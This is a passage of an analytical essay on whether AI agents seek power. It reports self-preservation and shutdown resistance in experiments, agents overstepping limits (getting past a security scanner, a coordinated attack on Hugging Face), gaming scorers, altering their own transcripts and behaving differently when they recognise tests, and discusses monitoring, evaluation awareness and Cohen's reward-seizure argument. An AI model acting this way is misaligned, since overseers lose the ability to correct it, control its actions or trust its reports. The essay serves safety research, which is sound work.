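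Suppose A is being switched off, and the others are things the robot could do if it stayed on. For three-quarters of these randomly chosen objectives, the robot does better by staying on, although none of them includes survival as a goal in itself. If staying on gives access to n end states, the share is n / (n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99.

The theorem extends this counting argument to larger environments with the right kind of symmetry. It assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and sees the whole state of its environment, and the version closest to this example also assumes that the agent cares mostly about where it ends up. Real agents don't fit these assumptions, but in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that agents don't have to choose perfectly for the result to hold. A decision procedure can show the same tendency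 if changing some setting redirects it toward different outcomes. Changing the prompt seems to do this to a language model. The flexibility that Christiano found reassuring may therefore be enough for the mathematical tendency to appear, although people don't choose prompts at random.

### What the theorem leaves open

Training doesn't produce random objectives either. Suppose developers have trained the robot to accept being switched off, so that A is ten times as likely to be its favourite end state as each of the others. It then goes left in 10 cases out of 13, or 77% of the time. The values it places on the end states might not be independent either. If B, C and D are the same warehouse painted in three colours, and the robot doesn't care about colour, they count as one end state. Without the training to accept being switched off, going right is then best only half the time.

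In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered agents whose desires are randomly selected and who are uncertain about the results of their choices. He found that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open for later. He didn't find a similar tendency toward the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Gallow also distinguishes the claim that power is useful to agents from the claim that they will pursue it. The second claim requires further assumptions about what agents want and how rational they are.

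It isn't always possible to say which choice brings more power. One job might offer money and another political influence, and which is more useful depends on a person's goals. Christian Tarsney makes this point in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not help much in predicting behaviour. He thinks it becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power could reach almost any outcome, so it matters less which one it prefers.

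An agent that finds power useful might still want only a little more of it, far less than it would need to disempower humanity. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems don't establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity.

The robot can illustrate this gap. Suppose each end state is worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the robot doesn't yet know what each is worth. The best of n end states is then worth n / (n + 1) on average. The robot can try to gain access to 99 end states, but it gets nothing if it fails.

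| End states it already has | Average value of the best one | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 24% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9% |

An agent that already has many options gains little from more, so even a small risk should deter it, while an agent with only one option might reasonably gamble to get others. This suggests the incentive to resist is strongest when people are about to take away most of what an agent can do, for example by shutting it down. But this reasoning depends on a value that can't go above 1. An open-ended objective such as "keep our sales growing" may have no such limit, so an agent pursuing it could always use more resources.

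Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on the theorem. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, and says that money, energy, computing power and social influence are useful for a very wide range of objectives. This seems right, especially for the objectives that companies are likely to give their agents. The theorem mainly shows that a system can have reason to avoid shutdown without any special desire for survival or power. We can't use it to estimate how likely a particular trained system is to avoid shutdown.

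### From seeing an advantage to taking it

Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This failure could do a lot of harm, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to take it off the grid.

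A strategically aware version of this system could recognise that such actions might help, but it still might not take them. Carlsmith allows that training might produce systems that never consider plans of this sort, since developers will presumably penalise any power-seeking they notice. Similarly, most people seem rarely to consider murder as a way of getting what they want, but he points out that it usually wouldn't get them what they want anyway. Power would help the grid system, so its planning would have to keep passing over something useful according to its own world model, which he calls "a delicate dance". The other possibility is that the system considers such plans but its objectives rate them very low.

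Many people don't seek much power, which is another reason for doubt. Carlsmith accepts that planning and strategic awareness aren't enough to produce power-seeking, which also depends on an agent's objectives, abilities and circumstances. Whether agents with ordinary objectives seek power is therefore a question for experiments.

In the experiment he describes, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying hidden and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of the boxes and ramps. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could use them to climb over walls. The training neither directly rewarded this behaviour nor discouraged it, and it isn't clear how much the agents were planning. The experiment shows that training can teach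 agents to gather resources as a means to another goal, but not that they would do so against their designers' wishes.

Shutdown experiments come closer to testing that. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of simple tasks on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down before they could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working. They did so in up to 97% of runs in some conditions. Some models interfered even when they were instructed not to.

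Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that an earlier version of this experiment had given the models conflicting instructions. The models were told to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, but not which was more important. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda specified that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting.

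This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but the argument about power doesn't depend on one. According to that argument, an agent will avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and the models seem to have acted for this reason. They also had to understand, in a very limited way, what would happen if the computer shut down, and use that knowledge. The effect of clearer instructions supports Christiano's view that people can still change what these systems pursue.

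Conflicting instructions probably don't explain all of the resistance, since the Palisade team still found some when the instructions were explicit. Models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. It's hard to see why a careful planner would treat the two so differently, so some of the behaviour may come from quirks of training that have little to do with weighing the benefits of staying on.

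In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic used a more elaborate scenario, giving 16 models harmless business goals and control of email at fictional companies. In some versions, a model learned that the company was about to replace it and found information it could use to stop this. Models from every developer they tested sometimes took harmful action, and in one version Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it. But the scenario was artificial, because it gave the model few other ways to succeed and put the damaging information right in front of it. A model may also act differently if it suspects that it is in a test.

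Carlsmith distinguishes between a system that might seek power in some physically possible situation and one that might do so in a situation it will actually meet. These experiments show that some models do the first, at least on a small scale. They don't measure how often ordinary work produces a similar situation, and their percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents will resist shutdown.

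Models' statements about shutdown do not reliably predict what they will do. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed attitude to shutdown, but even if a model has no such attitude, shutdown could still get in the way of a task it is carrying out.

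The evidence that language models gather resources they don't need is weaker still. Most of the block-stacking models stopped measuring too soon, even though extra measurements would have helped and they could take as many as they liked. An agent that took every useful resource it could get would have kept measuring. However, measurements of a block are a very minor resource, and newer agents may be more thorough.

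## Whether testing can catch a planner's failures

Researchers who run shutdown experiments want to know what a model would do outside them. Engineers can answer the equivalent question about an ordinary machine by repeating the test. Suppose an emergency pump fails 1% of the time. If engineers start it 300 times, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because the chance of 300 successful starts in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

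A broken pump is a *passive failure*, like the reactor meltdown in Carlsmith's comparison. In an *active failure*, the system works against the people trying to notice or correct the problem. Carlsmith worries most about systems more intelligent than those people. But he also points out that people can control many aspects of how they build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Testing is a large part of that control, so it matters whether tests can catch active failures.

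Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 1% of the jobs it thinks are real, but never in a job it recognises as a test.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Chance that 300 tests reveal the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 99% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the agent recognised 99% of tests, testers would need about 30,000 of them to get back to a 95% chance. Passed tests would lose their value, but a failed test would still be strong evidence that something was wrong.

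### The argument for not building long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues think that tests finding no failures in a sufficiently capable planner would be very weak evidence that it has none. Their concern is with *long-term planning agents*, algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. Cohen explained the reasoning on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, drawing on an earlier paper he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne.

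An agent might run a warehouse where a computer counts the parcels that leave on time and sends the agent a reward for each one. Cohen's argument depends on five conditions.

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations for what it observes. It will therefore consider the possibility that its reward depends on the number in the computer, whatever happens to the parcels.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
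3. It doesn't rule out in advance that changing the number would bring a high reward.
4. Trying this out isn't extremely costly.
5. Some course of action would let it take control from humans and keep it.

If all five hold, Cohen expects a sufficiently advanced agent to seize control of its reward and set it as high as possible. Its main incentive would then be to prevent interruptions. The chance of an interruption never falls to zero, and the agent could always use more energy to reduce it a little further. Cohen thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

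Testing such an agent by giving it a real opportunity to escape is risky because it might succeed. Testers could instead put it in a simulation where escape only seems possible. Cohen expects this to work for a while, until an agent sees through the simulation, realises that people will deploy it only if it passes, and behaves well. By then researchers might have published hundreds of papers showing that the method works, all based on agents that could be fooled.

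Cohen and colleagues propose banning long-term planning agents only above a certain level of capability. The law would define these agents and use measurable proxies for their capability. Cohen accepts that the ban would also stop some harmless systems, and he would relax it once researchers knew how to make the agents safe. He thinks some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody has a solid understanding of how to build one.

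The ban Cohen proposes is easier to defend than his prediction that a capable agent would probably take control. To justify the ban, he only has to show that the danger is serious and that nobody can check whether a particular agent would take control.

### Whether the argument fits trained models

As Soares argued, a system can end up with a different aim from the one its training rewarded. The warehouse agent might care about parcels, or about following its instructions. Cohen admits that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they wanted, and that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He thinks the third condition is much more plausible for reinforcement learners, because an agent that is open-minded about where reward comes from should get more of it. This is a reasonable expectation about very capable agents, but it isn't based on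 observations of existing ones.

Cohen described language models as an "unholy hybrid". They are technically reinforcement learners, but in his view they get their strength from imitating human text. His description fits less well now that developers train agents with reinforcement learning on whole runs.

The argument also depends on the agent caring about what happens after the test. An agent whose objective covers only the current episode gains nothing by behaving well now in order to be free later. Cohen proposed a design in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. Such an agent would have no reason to influence the outside world, but it would be too isolated for many commercial uses. Agents trained on runs of a few hours might likewise care only about the current run, though they could still cheat on a test within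 that run.

Recognising most tests may not be enough for an agent, either. To misbehave only when it is safe, it must also be confident that a real opportunity isn't another test. The robot that already had access to nine end states would not risk losing them for access to 99 if its chance of failure was above 9%, so a 10% chance that the opportunity was a trap would deter it. An agent with an open-ended objective, or one about to lose everything anyway, might accept a much larger risk.

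### What models do when they recognise a test

Models can often tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that Needham and colleagues introduced the term evaluation awareness in 2025 after showing that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from ones that resembled ordinary use. Later work on models that anyone can download found that larger models were better at this. But asking a model whether something is a test draws its attention to a question it might never have considered otherwise.

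Developers therefore usually count how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used this method on tasks that a model could pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and found that such mentions were extremely rare. The paper warns that models may sometimes be aware of a test without writing it down, so a low count is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed.

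*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) to its Python programs during tests but not in ordinary use. The model treats any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. If it adds the hints without mentioning a test in its reasoning, researchers can infer that it recognised one silently. When they steered its activations toward ordinary use, it added fewer hints. This suggests that testers could partly suppress evaluation awareness, although this may be harder in a model that developed it without deliberate training.

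Researchers agree less about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The same paper cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in 2025, in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. In a separate experiment, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from such thoughts, and in some cases it became more likely to misbehave in a *honeypot*, a situation designed to tempt it. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing these thoughts had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Such thoughts may affect answers less than actions, or recognising a test may influence those models less.

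Other studies have found that models often behave better when they mention being tested, but this is a correlation, and the least realistic tests might also be the easiest to pass. A result that is harder to dismiss comes from Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who report that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them safer even when they never mention being evaluated.

At least one outside evaluator has declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A few days after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. OpenAI also asked readers to consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring alongside the results.

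The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It made little progress on OpenAI's own biology tests but improved greatly on one by an outside company. thezvi suspects that it held back in tests it recognised, but the two sets of tests may just measure different skills.

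### Failures that took too long to appear

A test can miss a failure even if the model isn't hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access, the model did things the company's earlier tests had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's rules and posted them publicly. It took about an hour to get past the restrictions that should have stopped it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already used the idea in their entries.

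Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. In a half-hour test, the new model would have stayed within its limits too. OpenAI concluded that tests should last as long as the work a model will actually do.

In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised the attempt and tried again. This is a small-scale active failure, because the model treated a safeguard as an obstacle and planned around it. However, it told the user what it was doing. Each step might have looked acceptable alone, but someone who read the whole record could have caught it.

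OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Some of the model's misbehaviour may therefore have come from forgetting a rule rather than planning to break it.

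The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions when OpenAI replayed some of the earlier work with them. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. In one of them, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop, and the harm was low partly because the command happened to time out before it could run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest failure of the year happened during a test. On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,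 spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that others were running alongside them and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks.

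Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes for any of their tasks. They could have passed by submitting the codes, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its code improperly. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents' mistaken belief led hundreds of them to carry out an elaborate attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked.

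The way the agents organised themselves is some of the best evidence of planning outside a laboratory task. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which METR estimates was about 10% of all assignments on the board. The recipients often passed on parts of the work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent. The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone.

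It is harder to say whether each agent was maximising its own reward, as Cohen assumes. They all tried to get a passing score and put enormous effort into influencing the scorer. But some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. Some of these agents may have had little to lose, because they thought they had already seen a code improperly and would be disqualified. A reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that one agent refused to join because it considered the attack malicious.

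The agents also researched ways to alter their own transcripts. They succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, though only on a small scale. This is the clearest active failure of the year because, unlike a melting reactor, the agents changed the records that testers and investigators rely on to find out what happened.

METR was limited in what it could establish. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, although METR says the account omits nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The same LessWrong discussion includes a complaint that these terms were too restrictive and a suggestion that the law should make companies submit to investigation after serious incidents.

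The agents knew they were being scored, but that didn't make them behave well. They did what they thought would earn a pass, and they had no reason to think that leaving Hugging Face alone would count. A test of one skill can therefore expose a failure that nobody was looking for. Such tests may expose fewer of these failures once models expect to be checked for them. OpenAI has since tested whether GPT-6 Astra declines to exploit a honeypot during difficult ExploitGym problems, and a model that has learned to look for such traps could pass because it recognized the honeypot.

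OpenAI's ordinary monitoring was too slow to prevent the damage. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Stuart Russell, one of Cohen's co-authors, said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. METR did not investigate that part of the incident.

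### Later tests and incidents

The UK AI Security Institute gave agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cyber tasks that involved real external systems. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions and describes the tests as permissive. In one test, an agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8% (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). Those 10 runs averaged nearly two such actions each, so an agent that took one may have been more likely to take another. The 8% figure can't be applied to ordinary office work, where agents have different tasks and stricter limits.

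Testing can catch a model's failures before release. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting the kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

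A case from October bears on Cohen's prediction about simulations. Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked about 40 agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, an account on a Russian technology site, the agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark, and pretended to be its staff. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

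The researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy and found their way back to the real one. Cohen expects capable agents to recognise simulations, but these agents didn't start behaving well to satisfy their testers. They were trying to get the answers, and the copy was no use for that. Epoch also set up a channel through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, along with 36,411 requests to a test system it had prepared.

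### Planning or faulty set-ups

Most of these incidents required a human mistake as well as a capable agent. OpenAI set impossible tasks and ran the agents on shared systems. Trajectory Labs deliberately set an impossible task and provided live internet access. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues that the year's incidents were not solely failures of AI. In some of them, he notes, testers told models they were in a simulation while a configuration error left the models connected to the real internet. A model might then attack a real company because it had been told the target was simulated, so the attack would be poor evidence that the model is disposed to break rules.

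Forescout sells security products, but its argument is sound, if incomplete. Better isolation would have prevented much of the harm, but a weakness in the set-up does not explain why one model exploits it and another stops. OpenAI's own comparison is the most useful evidence on this point. Its earlier models gave up when they met similar restrictions, while the long-running model kept looking until it found a way through. Its greater persistence made a previously harmless flaw harmful, as we would expect if skill at long tasks makes an agent more likely to treat a restriction as one more obstacle.

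An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November doesn't fit this explanation. After a reset of its context, an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. If so, it was a side effect, and nobody has shown that it served any objective.

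None of the published accounts shows an agent seeking lasting power for an objective of its own. Where the motive is clear, the agents were trying to complete a task or obtain a score that people had set. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, nevertheless calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that communicating secretly and influencing the evaluator are useful to any system that tries very hard to finish its task. That explanation makes the agents seem less sinister, but it supports the concern about planning, because an agent doesn't need a hidden long-term goal to work against its testers if doing so helps it pass.

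These cases may not be representative, because companies investigate and publish only some of what they find. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then repeat an incident with a less persistent model in the same faulty set-up, or with the original model in a corrected set-up.

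## Whether the same work could be done without such systems

Cohen and colleagues want to ban the most capable long-term planners because nobody can test them adequately. Such a ban would sacrifice less if other kinds of AI could do the same work. Carlsmith says it would be a substantial comfort to learn that they could, and he gives some reasons for hope. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting people's responses didn't seem to require planning, at least at the performance levels systems had reached in 2021. Specialisation helps in many jobs, and a specialised system may not need to know much about the rest of the world. The risks of planners might also lead companies to build something else.

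### Three reasons to expect planners

Carlsmith still expects strong incentives to build planners, mostly because they are so useful. Even a system that only forecasts wheat prices might do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. Strategic awareness is useful too, because it is closely related to understanding what is going on and dealing with people.

Planners might also be the cheapest way to automate tasks that don't require planning. Developers have little training data for many useful tasks, so it may be more efficient to train one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly than to build a separate system for each. Carlsmith compares this to a market in which flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, so manufacturers have an incentive to use it even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables.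 He adds that training on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system from learning about its own situation.

Finally, planning might arise as a by-product of training a network hard enough to predict text, and the developers might not notice. The rhyming experiments suggest that such planning arises on a small scale. Several simple systems might also interact in ways that amount to planning, though nobody designed them to.

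Carlsmith is wary of his own argument about usefulness because he thinks people have a poor record when they claim that an AI system will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it. Similarly, a squirrel that buries nuts for the winter may not be planning, even though it seems to be. This caution applies less to work in new situations that allow little trial and error, because a system has had no chance to learn the right habits for them.

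### Tools that only give advice

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build *tool AI*. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the user the result, as Google Maps shows a route, but it doesn't carry out the action. For example, a sales tool might list three offers to make to a client, with the chance that the client will accept each one. A salesperson would then choose an offer and send it.

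Such a tool could still be a planner in Carlsmith's sense, since he includes systems that only answer questions. If its objective were to get signatures, it might exaggerate the client's interest in the offer it favours. But the salesperson would have a chance to notice, and the tool couldn't send anything itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose out to agents because people mostly want results rather than advice. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Branwen says that we really want to arrive without having to drive, rather than have Google Maps tell us the best route. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there". He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can decide what to read, which experiments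 to run and how long to think about each problem will learn more than one that can't.

Branwen's argument about results concerns what people will buy, so it doesn't show that tools can't do the work. A company with a good tool and a salesperson could still win the client, though perhaps more slowly. His argument about intelligence is a more serious challenge to Karnofsky's proposal. If it is right, the best tools will have to plan internally, and the difference between a tool and an agent will depend mainly on whether a person decides what to do with the plan.

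### The automated chief executive

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes replacing the single general agent with *comprehensive AI services*. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate contracts, another design circuits, and others develop new services. Together they could do everything people want from a general AI system, without any one of them pursuing a broad goal.

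Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. Someone could accept those arguments and still want an ordinary planner to run a sales campaign. His main reply is that a collection of services can itself be a planner. In his example, a company automates its chief executive's strategic work by combining four systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on long-term earnings, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical. The fourth divides the chosen plan into sub-tasks and assigns them to other systems.

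Suppose the company tells the combined system to carry out whichever plan has the highest predicted earnings, as long as the predicted chance of approval is at least 90%.

| Plan | Predicted extra earnings | Predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Raise prices by 5% | €2 million | 99% |
| Close a loss-making warehouse | €4 million | 95% |
| Hide the delivery fee until customers have paid | €9 million | 20% |

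The system closes the warehouse, and the fourth part assigns the work of ending the lease, moving the stock and redirecting deliveries. None of the parts is trying to make the company money. The earnings predictor, for example, would work equally well on a rival's plans. But the whole system chooses plans for their predicted earnings and carries them out, so it meets Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. If its predictions cover the effects of gaining and losing power, it is also strategically aware.

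Drexler may therefore be right that no single part needs to be a general planner, but building systems from bounded parts doesn't by itself rule out planners. Carlsmith adds that Drexler's own report contains similar examples. The argument about power could also apply to the whole system. If the first part proposes moving the company's money out of the board's reach, the earnings predictor might rate this highly, because the board could otherwise shut the system down and end its profitable work. Only the approval predictor could then stop the proposal.

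That predictor becomes less reliable as the system considers more plans. Suppose every unacceptable plan would earn more than any acceptable one, and the approval predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly passing each unacceptable plan, independently of the others. If the first part proposes 10 unacceptable plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. The chance is 63% for 100 plans and almost 100% for 1,000. Since the system picks the most profitable plan that passes, with 1,000 it would almost certainly choose an unacceptable one. This looks like an agent finding a way around the law, though no part of the system has that aim.

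The modular design still has advantages over a single network. People can read and change the rule for choosing plans, and they can inspect the plans passed between its parts. Carlsmith points out that people could also do some of the sub-tasks themselves, including oversight. Someone could review each chosen plan before the fourth part assigns any work, or the real panel of judges could replace the system that predicts its opinion. But he warns that a human step makes no difference unless it constrains what the whole system does. For example, a manager who approves every plan without reading it provides no protection.

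Checks also take time. If an AI system does its part of a job in an hour and a person takes another hour to check it, making the system ten times as fast reduces the total from 120 minutes to 66. The check then takes up 91% of the total, so the company has a much stronger reason to drop it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that such pressures will lead to more complete automation. Drexler thinks human oversight need not slow progress much, because people can direct the work and review its results without approving every step.

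### An AI system that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop *Scientist AI*, a system intended to have no stake in what happens. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, argue that current training methods produce goals nobody intended. Models that imitate people may also imitate their drives, and models rewarded for approval may learn to influence the people who give it.

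The design first changes the training data. If a shop's website promises delivery in two days, the data record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. Whether the shop delivers in two days is a separate statement, to which the predictor has to assign a probability. The predictor can use that statement to explain other data, such as customers' complaints. A user can therefore ask what is true instead of what people tend to write.

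The predictor learns to estimate the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement is true given the data and some starting assumptions. Under Bengio's rule, training must never score a prediction by what happened after someone used it. For example, a prediction that a bank was about to fail might cause a panic that made it fail. If training rewarded the predictor for this, it could learn to cause events instead of foreseeing them. The panic could appear in the data for a later predictor, but it could not count in favour of the one that caused it.

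Separate code decides what to do with each answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if

ln(odds of H if released) − ln(odds of H if withheld) > α

where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and α is a limit that people set. If releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69. A system with α set at 0.5 would withhold it.

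This protection would fail if the predictor itself were dangerous and consistently underestimated harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a limit on the probability that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were a million, it could be as high as one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on R and C both being small.

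Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to make many errors that fit together, which is unlikely by chance. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward the consequences of an answer. Carlsmith's point about by-products is a reason for doubt, because a network that predicts people well must be able to represent plans and deception, and training might also lead it to use these abilities in choosing its own answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to keep giving false estimates of harm, and that training penalises inaccurate estimates. This is a good reply, but it relies on an assumption about training that experiments have yet to test.

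The proof also leaves out much of what could go wrong. It treats the Bayesian posterior as the standard, so an honest predictor will rate a poisonous chemical as safe if nothing in the data suggests otherwise. It doesn't cover people misusing accurate predictions or building agents on top of the predictor. In the automated chief executive example, an honest earnings predictor would still help the company choose among its plans. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. That seems most likely if people use it to build agents.

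### Training that limits foresight

Another option is to build agents but change what training teaches them to plan for. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". This resembles rating an hour of an agent's work by how promising it looks for a six-month project.

In ordinary training on whole runs, the credit for step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward,

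r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

whereas MONA uses

r_t + a_t

where a_t is an overseer's judgement, made without waiting for the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. Suppose the sales agent promises an impossible delivery date, and the client signs a week later. Ordinary training makes such promises more likely, because the signature earns a reward. MONA makes them more likely only if the overseer approves of the promise itself.

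Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, it learned to hide information in a summary for use in a later decision. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent could block a camera to earn rewards it shouldn't have received. MONA prevented these strategies even though the overseer couldn't recognise them as cheating.

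The method reduces performance when the overseer undervalues a good step. In the sales agent example, the agent chooses between a small order worth 6 and a larger contract worth 8 on average. If the overseer underestimates the client's interest and values the contract at only 5, the agent will learn to take the small order and earn 2 less on average. Ordinary training could correct this mistake, because the agent would try the contract many times and training would reward the results.

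The same restriction makes MONA safer, because training can't reinforce a long-term strategy unless its steps seem worthwhile to the overseer. Companies will give up little performance if their overseers are good judges of the work, but they may give up a great deal in fields where the best strategies surprise experts, as some of AlphaGo's moves did. We can't tell from two-step tasks and a grid world how much they would give up on a project that takes months. MONA also controls only what this stage of training rewards, so a model could still plan in ways it had learned from text.

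### What developers have built

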